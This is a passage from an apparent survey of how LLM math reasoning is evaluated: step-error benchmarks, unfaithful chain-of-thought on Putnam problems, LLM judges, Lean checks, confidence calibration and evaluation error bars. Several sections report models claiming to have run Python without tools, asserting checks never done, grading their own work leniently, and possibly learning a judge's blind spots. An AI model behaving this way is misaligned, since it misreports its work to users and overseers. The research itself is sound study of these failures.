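Mathematicians, rather than programs, usually check traces written in natural language. The best-known example is PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The labels are less useful for testing checkers than their number suggests, because many of the labelled solutions stop at the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K's test data.

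ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models generated the solutions. The task is to find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but produce wrong results.

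Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions with the help of reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three out of five annotators agreed on the location of the first error. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, which shows that even experts often disagree about where a proof first goes wrong.

Among solutions with right answers, the share labeled as having at least one error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The Omni-MATH figure is close to the one half that Guo and colleagues found for two reasoning models on olympiad-type problems. The high shares on olympiad problems are partly explained by the fact that missing justifications counted as errors, not only false statements.

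The solutions in ProcessBench are short, averaging five to nine steps, and come from 2024 models that mostly predate long reasoning traces. The first-error rule suits these solutions better than it suits long traces with backtracking, where a model may correct its first mistake much later.

ProcessBench scores a checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on erroneous solutions, $A_e$, and on correct ones, $A_c$:

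$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

A checker that accepts everything gets $A_c = 1$ and $A_e = 0$, so it scores zero.

Zheng and colleagues found that most existing step graders did badly on problems outside GSM8K and MATH. Their own grader, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, did better. Several of the weaker graders were trained on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often continuations from it reach the right final answer. Such labels can reward a wrong step that leads to a right answer, which is the problem step labels are supposed to solve. In the pens trace with two slips, "2 ÷ 3 = 0.75" would get a good rating if the model usually went on to write 8. Similarly, in the more recent *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on machine-made labels had a very low $F_1$ on ProcessBench, and the best grader overall was trained on a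 large additional set of step labels.

A checker can also pick the right step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a handshake-counting problem in which the model correctly identified step 2 as the error, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of the correct 12. The paper therefore also requires the checker to supply a correction that leads to the right answer.

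First-error labels can show how solutions fail as well as where. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) used a sequence of judge models to classify 1,156 wrong answers to matrix problems by their first error. The judges' labels matched human labels in 92.6% of the cases checked. This task is easier than the one in ProcessBench because every answer was already known to be wrong.

On the hardest of these problems, finding the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, models often set up the calculation correctly but invented the result. Many wrote that they had used Python or another tool, although they had no tools. Such a trace is invalid, and also unfaithful because it describes a computation that never took place. The eigenvalues of a matrix must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and 9 of 20 fabricated answers that the researchers examined met this condition, which made them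 hard to dismiss at a glance.

### Shortcuts on Putnam problems

The Putnam is a very hard American contest for undergraduates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for places where a model reaches the right answer to a Putnam problem by a clearly illogical step that it never acknowledges. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess.

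One problem from 2024 asks for which positive integers $n$ there are positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

The correct answer is $n = 1$ only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried a single triple for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every $n \geq 2$. The trace contains no such examination. A proof for $n \geq 3$ can show that $a$, $b$ and $c$ must all be even, so halving them repeatedly would give an endless series of smaller solutions, which is impossible. The case $n = 2$ needs a similar argument using divisibility by 3.

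To find such cases, the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and had a judge model identify the steps that led to the answer. The judge then answered eight yes/no questions about each step, such as whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether it is later retracted. A person reviewed every flagged solution. The table shows how many solutions with correct answers contained a confirmed shortcut.

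| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13 of 69 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 5 of 114 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 3 of 79 | DeepSeek-R1: 2 of 172 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 10 of 51 | QwQ-32B-Preview: 1 of 115 |

The reasoning model had the lower rate in each pair, but the exact rates are less certain. When the researchers switched to a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 24 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 solutions and 17 of R1's 172. Those counts appear to come from the judge alone, so some may be false alarms. The first judge may also have missed real shortcuts, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe their own rates as a lower bound.

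Guo and colleagues found a much higher rate, one half, mainly because they also counted gaps in the reasoning, whereas these rates include only shortcuts that are blatant, essential to the answer and never retracted.

Memorisation could produce this pattern, since a model that has memorised an answer can give it without a proof. To test this, the researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2024 exam, which took place after the model's training data ended. The judge flagged 17 shortcuts, and manual review confirmed 14. They also reran the model on the problems where it had taken shortcuts. It took a shortcut in 17 of 26 new attempts, but only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer. Counting shortcuts only among right answers therefore misses most of them.

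The paper calls these shortcuts unfaithful as well as illogical, partly because the models could recognise them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was shown its own steps in a separate chat, it marked 17 of the 21 shortcut steps as clearly illogical, but only 88 of the other 1,240. This is good evidence that the model can identify such steps when asked, but it doesn't show that the model had detected the flaws while writing them. The case that the shortcuts are invalid is much stronger than the case that they are unfaithful.

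The same team also searched for silent repairs, in which a model writes an error and later continues with the correct value without acknowledging the error. The pens trace with two slips is close to this. Five ordinary models made silent repairs in at most 0.12% of their right answers on GSM8K and between 0.4% and 2.1% on MATH. The researchers suspect that memorised solutions explain these cases.

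### Grading whole proofs

These studies all look for bad steps behind right answers, whereas a proof contest grades the derivation itself. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), expert human graders scored several reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. Some of these models did very well on the AIME, which grades only the final answer.

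That result is out of date. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. An investor reported that four more models got full marks in his own test. Models still fell short on research problems in June 2026. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch of First Proof, a set of research-level questions.

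These scores come from different kinds of graders. Human experts marked the 2025 USAMO solutions, while a panel of three language models marked those from 2026. MathArena, which ran the 2026 test, used a panel because models tend to mark their own work too generously. Its judges grade proofs criterion by criterion, according to Stanford AIMS's *MathArena*. At the IMO, the organisers graded only the solutions from Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Agents based on Claude graded the other four, including Anthropic's, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026).

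The officially graded results leave little doubt that models now write valid olympiad proofs. But graders read the submitted solution, which may be quite different from the trace. A trace can contain many pages of false starts and unjustified guesses even when the submitted proof is clean, so full marks are weak evidence that the trace is valid.

### How reliable are judge models?

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judge models on 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme with points for each step. For comparison, the judges also marked 224 answers that language models wrote to the same problems in the style of students. Human experts had marked both sets. The table shows how often a judge's mark differed from the expert's by two points or more, which usually means that the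 judge missed a substantial step or gave credit for one that wasn't there.

| Judge | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A vague marking scheme can't explain these errors. When a second person marked 50 of the students' answers, the two people gave identical marks on 82% of them and differed by less than two points on the rest.

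The second column matters more for grading models, and even there the best judge made a serious error on about one answer in eight. These answers imitate students' work, so the error rates might differ for olympiad proofs or raw traces. The judges are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may grade more accurately.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed most from the experts'. The largest group was 26 answers where they differed over how much to penalise a mistake, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini overlooked logical gaps that the experts penalised. Averaging over many answers wouldn't remove these errors, because most of them raise the mark.

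Judges that have no reference solution can be far more lenient. *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava et al., 2025) gave judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers to MATH problems and asked whether each was correct. On algebra, the best judge, Qwen3-30B, caught 57% of the wrong answers. Llama 3 70B caught 22%, and the smallest Llama model caught 3%. Overall accuracy is a misleading way to report such results, because a judge that accepted every answer would still be 50% accurate.

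Some of the rise in USAMO scores between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from the change of graders. But that change can't account for much of a jump from under 5% to 95%, particularly as the IMO's own graders gave full marks to two models a few months later. Lenient grading is a bigger concern when two models are only a few points apart, or when a model trains against a judge and can learn which gaps the judge overlooks.

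### What a Lean check certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from Lean's axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, so a persuasive proof with a gap fails. The main precautions are to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof through with a warning.

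An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel doesn't check the translation. For the Putnam problem above, the formal statement should say that $n = 1$ works and that no other $n$ does. If the translator leaves out the second half, the triple $a = 3$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ proves the theorem, because 6 + 6 = 12. Lean would accept this proof even though it omits the hard part of the problem, which is ruling out every other $n$.

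Mistranslations can be subtler than this. Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, so 2 ÷ 3 is 0. If someone states the pens problem in whole numbers and works out the price of one pen first, Lean will accept a proof that 12 pens cost nothing. A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean's conventions therefore has to check the statement, though the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

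Lean doesn't check the informal trace. A model could write the pens trace with two slips and then give a correct formal proof that the total is 8. Lean's automated procedures, called tactics, can also fill in steps, so the formal proof may contain reasoning that the model never wrote out. The proof also doesn't show how the model found its answer, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness.

Checking the trace itself would require translating each step into Lean, and any step could be mistranslated. The iGSM checker avoids this only because the models it checks learn to write every step in a fixed format that a program can read.

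## Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Most people who put a problem to a model have neither an answer key nor a Lean proof. A model that could tell when it was right would help them even if they never read its trace, so researchers have models state a confidence with each answer. Whether the model then counts as reliable depends on which property one wants:

- *Calibration.* Of the answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% are right.
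- *Discrimination.* Right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.
- *Repeatability.* The model gets the same problem right every time it tries.

A model can have any one of these without the other two.

### Scoring a set of confidences

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers. Write $c_j$ for its confidence in answer $j$, from 0 to 1, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins $I_1, \ldots, I_B$ by confidence, usually ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

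$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|I_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(I_b) - \text{conf}(I_b)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

AUROC measures discrimination. If $c^+$ is the confidence of a random right answer and $c^-$ that of a random wrong one, then

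$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

A score of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidences would get.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, eight right ones with a stated confidence of 0.9 and two wrong ones at 0.6. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But the 0.9 bin is off by 0.1 and the 0.6 bin is off by 0.6, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The stated confidences are inaccurate but still very useful, because a user who accepted only answers above 0.75 would accept only right answers. Someone with a set of graded answers could also easily correct them by relabeling 0.9 as 1 and 0.6 as 0, which would lower the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC at 1.

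A second model is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. Nobody could use these confidences to find the wrong answers, and mapping 0.95 to another value would not help, because all the answers would still share the same confidence.

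The Brier score doesn't show whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones either. The second model's confidences can't separate them, yet it has the better (lower) score, about 0.048 against 0.08 for the first model, because it makes fewer mistakes. *Calibration* and *discrimination* therefore need separate measures, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence stated before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and Brier.

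### Why an easy benchmark flatters a model

If the second model gets only 40% of problems right on a harder benchmark and its stated confidence stays at 0.95, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.55. Its ECE was 0 on the first benchmark only because this fixed confidence happened to match its accuracy on those problems.

A model's confidence may not fall on harder problems, even when its accuracy does. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, got 21.4% of MATH problems right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, and 3.3% of 2024 AIME problems right with an ECE of 0.710. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.70 on MATH and 0.74 on the AIME, which is slightly higher on the far harder exam.

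*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated confidences above 85% even when they were wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that always stated the same high confidence would have a correlation of exactly −1, because its ECE would be that confidence minus its accuracy. The correlations are based on five question sets, in which the only advanced mathematics was MMLU's abstract algebra subset, so they provide little direct evidence about contest problems.

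More reasoning had mixed effects. On GPQA, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. But on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on those questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals the average confidence, and the rise means that more reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

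Mei and colleagues also gave each trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence level. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but worsened it for Claude.

Confidence can be much further off on proof tasks. When models had to fill gaps in proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the worst models' confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. For almost all models, the largest errors came at high or very high confidence. A few models were well calibrated. The paper attributes this to some training signal that tied their confidence to correctness, which is a reasonable guess about undisclosed training.

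On easy benchmarks, AUROC is undefined for a model that makes no mistakes and depends on a handful of problems for a model that makes very few. AUROC is also unreliable on small benchmarks. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.576 for gpt-oss-20b on 60 AIME problems, with a standard deviation of 0.211. That is compatible with anything from a ranking worse than chance to a fairly good one.

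### Answers without a confidence

These scores can include only answers with a stated confidence. *Coverage* is the share of responses that state one, and it can completely change a result.

A model can look perfectly calibrated if it omits its confidence on the problems it mostly gets wrong, because the ECE here counts only responses that state a confidence. Suppose a model gets 57 of 60 easy problems right and 10 of 40 hard ones, and states a confidence of 0.95 only on the easy ones. Its ECE over those 60 responses is 0. A second model that gives identical answers but states 0.95 on all 100 has an ECE of 0.28, because it is right on only 67.

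One would expect missing answers mainly on hard problems, where long traces hit length limits and models stop following the required format. Mei and colleagues found that all four models completed over 97% of questions, but the rate fell with more reasoning, most visibly on science questions full of notation. Del and colleagues discarded responses without a valid answer or confidence, which removed less than 1% of questions because most had other usable samples.

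Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid most missing confidences by asking again. If a response from their untrained model has no readable confidence, they append a sentence saying that thinking time is over and have the model complete it with a confidence between 0 and 100. This keeps every problem in the comparison, but some of the confidences then come from a different prompt. Researchers who don't ask again should report coverage and compare models on the problems that all of them covered. Readers should check ReFIne's confidence results for both.

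### Right once or right every time

Two models with a pass@1 of 50% can differ greatly in consistency. One might solve half the problems every time and never solve the rest, while the other solves each problem on half of its attempts. If a benchmark counts a problem as solved only when all 16 attempts are correct, the first model still scores 50%, and the second scores about 0.002%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, turned this into a score called G-Pass@$k$. For each problem the model gives $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. The score is the chance that, among $k$ of those answers drawn at random, at least a share $\tau$ is right:

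$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{\min(c,k)} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The expectation is an average over problems. All $k$ answers must be right when $\tau = 1$, while one right answer is enough when $\tau$ is close to 0. A problem that a model gets right on 40 of 48 attempts has a pass@1 of 83%, but a G-Pass@16 of only about 3% with $\tau = 1$.

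On a bilingual set of contest and exam problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.1% when it gave one answer without random sampling. It scored 83.6% when at least half of 16 answers had to be right, and 69.5% when all 16 did. OpenAI's o1-mini fell much further on problems from the 2024 AIME, from an average accuracy of 60.3% to 15.6% when all 16 answers had to be right. Newer models would do better, but the gap shows how much average accuracy can leave out about a model's consistency on individual problems. It doesn't measure how much a whole benchmark score varies between runs.

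Repeated success also differs from mere consistency. A model that charges 18 pounds for the pens on every attempt is perfectly consistent.

### Asking, reading probabilities, or sampling again

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. This takes a single response and works with closed models, but the stated values cluster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Most of each model's stated confidences fell at a few high values, even when the answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

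Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities can use those instead. But once a reasoning model has written "4 × 2 = 8" in the pens trace, it is almost certain to give 8 as its answer, whether or not the earlier steps were sound. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens and got an AUROC of only 0.52 on mathematics, close to chance. Their explanation is that the model has usually settled on an answer by the time it finishes reasoning, so the final probabilities reflect that choice and not its earlier uncertainty.

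A third measure is the share of repeated attempts that agree with the most common answer. It takes a lot of compute because each attempt requires a full trace. It is also coarse, since with two samples the share can only be 0.5 or 1. Shukla and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many samples can agree because they rest on the same misconception.

Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models, comparing two ways to estimate confidence: asking the model how confident it is, and measuring how often its repeated answers agree. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models and over GSM8K, the AIME and a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

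| Source of confidence | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Average of the two | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |

Combining agreement between samples with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was zero. The combination may work partly because agreement between two samples sorts the problems into only two groups, which leaves many ties for the stated confidences to break. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals were less correlated in mathematics than in other subjects, so each added more information to the other.

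The average does not show how much the results differ between benchmarks. On the AIME, agreement between two samples scored 0.826, compared with 0.664 for asking once, but on GSM8K agreement scored lower than asking once. The AIME figures are noisy, but the direction makes sense because two independent mistakes on an AIME problem will rarely produce the same answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

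A reward for right answers alone gives a model nothing for admitting doubt, so Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier term from it. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores −0.81. If the stated confidence had been 0.2, the wrong answer would have scored −0.04.

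To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model does best by stating its true probability of being right. The square is essential because if the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and $z$, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by claiming 100%.

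When the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, the expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The Brier term alone wouldn't ensure this, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. Some other scoring rules that reward honest confidence wouldn't work in place of the Brier term. At honest confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09 with the Brier term but about −0.31 with the logarithmic penalty. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence has a reward of 0, so with the logarithmic penalty the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

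Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The table shows averages over the three test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Reward for right answers | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
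| The same, plus a separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Short fine-tuning, then the Brier term | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The Brier term cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a classifier given the ordinary model's finished solutions reached the same ECE and a higher AUROC. The classifier is a second model of the same size, so using it takes more compute. On mathematics, then, the new reward's main advantage is convenience. The case for it was stronger on other subjects, where the Brier-trained model's AUROC was 0.60 and the classifier's fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, though all of these are low.

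The first two rows show that ECE on mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.26 after ordinary training, even though the paper's main claim is that such training damages calibration. ECE improved because the model got more problems right. Its accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points, which would account for the fall by itself. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 0.95 to 0.99. Its AUROC also dropped below chance.

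The short fine-tuning in the last row was meant to make the model discuss its uncertainty more specifically. After reinforcement learning alone, these discussions stayed generic and seldom mentioned a particular step, so a model can evidently state its confidence more accurately without explaining its doubts better. Damani and colleagues therefore first trained the model on analyses of 500 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best scores on mathematics, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for right answers.

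When Wang and colleagues repeated the method on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve. They attribute this to the model's stated confidences clustering around a few values. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen values that the model states, and it adjusts each one in proportion to how often the model states it. If a model nearly always states 0.95, training rarely rewards it for stating 0.3, even when 0.3 would receive a higher reward. Across eight attempts at a problem, the models they trained this way used fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average.

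The finished model nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.824 on the mathematics tests, compared with 0.719 before training. The training setup may explain the discrepancy, because it kept only problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. This removed the very easy and the hopeless problems, which are the simplest to rank. The model hadn't learned to adjust its confidence to a benchmark's overall difficulty. From MATH-500 to the harder MinervaMath, its accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

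To fix this, they spread the confidences out before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each problem and fine-tune the model on a target halfway between the problem's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for every target value, and they train the model on the confidence for wrong answers but not on the reasoning. This preparation lowered the ECE after the same reinforcement learning from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics tests, with an AUROC of 0.863.

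### Is it self-knowledge?

A model could get a good AUROC by lowering its confidence on problems that are hard for language models in general, even if it had no information about its own abilities.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models' confidence reflects their own abilities. They asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could solve each item in six benchmarks, including 500 problems from MATH and 1,000 from Omni-MATH, and then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects each model's own abilities, a model that says it can solve a problem should do better on it than one that says it can't. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 0 when the difference in confidence does not help predict the difference in performance.

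The averages were tiny, at 0.072 on MATH, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.037 on a set of factual questions. Pairs of unequal strength accounted for some of this, since a strong model that answers yes more often than a weak one will look self-aware. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH it survived mainly in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, with a median $\tau$ of 0.129. The responses suggest this is because the reasoning models, when asked whether they *could* solve a problem, often worked through it first and then reported how that had gone. Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they want to measure how well a model can predict its success without attempting the problem.

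This result is discouraging for a system that has to decide which model should receive a problem, because it needs the forecast before any model solves it. But someone who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it should want a confidence based on an actual attempt. Most of the studies above ask for confidence after or alongside the solution, so this finding doesn't contradict them.

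The explanation also leaves open why pairs of reasoning models showed no significant relationship, since each model should gain some information about its own attempt by trying the problem. The two models may succeed and fail on too many of the same problems for a difference to appear, or an attempt may give a model information about how hard the problem is but not about whether its own solution contains a mistake.

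In a second test, GPT-4o answered the yes-or-no question 20 times for each MATH problem. The share of yeses predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.630. The average verdict of all the models was a better predictor of GPT-4o's success (0.742). So was a simple classifier (0.703) that counted features such as hedges and self-corrections in GPT-4o's reasoning about its confidence. That reasoning evidently contained information that the yes-or-no answers left out. The comparison with the all-model average is weaker evidence against GPT-4o's self-assessment, because averaging over different models cancels errors that 20 samples from one model share. GPT-4o also isn't a reasoning model, and a yes-or-no answer is less precise than a number.

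Even accurate confidence helps only if the model acts on it. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this step separately by supplying the confidence themselves. They cut off a model's trace where its reasoning ended and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then answered or called a tool for help. A separate run without the tool showed whether it could solve the problem alone.

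Across nine open reasoning models, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher with the sentence of doubt than with the confident sentence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. But a median of only 42% of the decisions that differed from the model's uninterrupted run were appropriate, meaning that the model now sought help with a problem it couldn't solve alone or answered a problem it could solve without help. This was a median of only 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

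A model that always followed the sentence would, by construction, do no better than random selection, so the low figure partly reflects how often the models followed it. Their tool use still matched their limits to some extent. In 17 of 18 experiments without any added sentence, the open models called the tool more often on problems they couldn't solve, although the median difference was only 5.6 points. Qwen3-4B also selected clearly better than chance on one of the two tasks, by 18.8 points.

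Both tasks used general, non-mathematical questions that combine several facts. The experimenters also supplied the doubt, so the study can't show whether models' own doubts are accurate. It does suggest that a sentence such as "I'm not sure about this" in a trace can change what a model does next, even when the model has no particular reason to be unsure.

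## How much do scores change when only the test settings change?

A model that solves 9 of 30 AIME problems today may solve 11 tomorrow, raising its score by 6.7 percentage points even though the model has not changed. Many published training gains are no bigger than this, so the first step is to measure how much scores vary by chance.

### The error in a single run

Suppose a model's true accuracy on AIME-type problems is $p$, and it answers $n$ of them once each. Each answer scores 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent answers has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the standard error is the square root of that:

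$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 30% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 30} = 0.084$, or 8.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 14% to 46%, although the normal approximation behind this interval is rough for so few problems. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 on GSM8K.

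Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. The error then has two sources: the model may answer the same problem differently each time, and a different draw might have been easier or harder. If $x$ is the model's chance of solving a random problem, $\sigma^2 = x(1-x)$ is the variance of one answer to it, and the evaluator averages $K$ answers per problem, then

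$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score varies a lot between runs, and averaging many runs removes nearly all the error. If a model instead solves only the same 9 of the 30 problems every time, it always scores exactly 30%. Its standard error is still 8.4 points, however many runs are averaged, because another set of 30 might have contained 6 problems it can solve, or 12.

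Real models are somewhere in between. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the smallest distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ten times on the 2024 AIME. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives a rough split of the error, in points:

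| Answers per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Treating ten answers to each of 30 problems as 300 independent results would give a standard error of 2.6 points, well under half the real figure.

Whether the middle column matters depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that sampling error is enough if one cares only about the particular problems tested, as with a list of famous open questions. But people use the 2024 AIME to estimate how good a model is at contest mathematics in general.

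Gains also depend on the choice of problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning on four years of the AIME, with 16 answers per problem. The gain was 8.1 points on the 2022 exam, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. Sampling contributes a standard error of little more than 2 points to each gain, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between the exams. Testing on only the 2025 exam would have shown more than twice the gain of testing on only the 2023 exam.

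### Comparing two models on the same problems

If two models take different exams, the errors in their scores add up:

$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

If they take the same exam, an evaluator can subtract the scores problem by problem and find the standard error of the differences. Their variance is

$$\text{Var}(s_B - s_A) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

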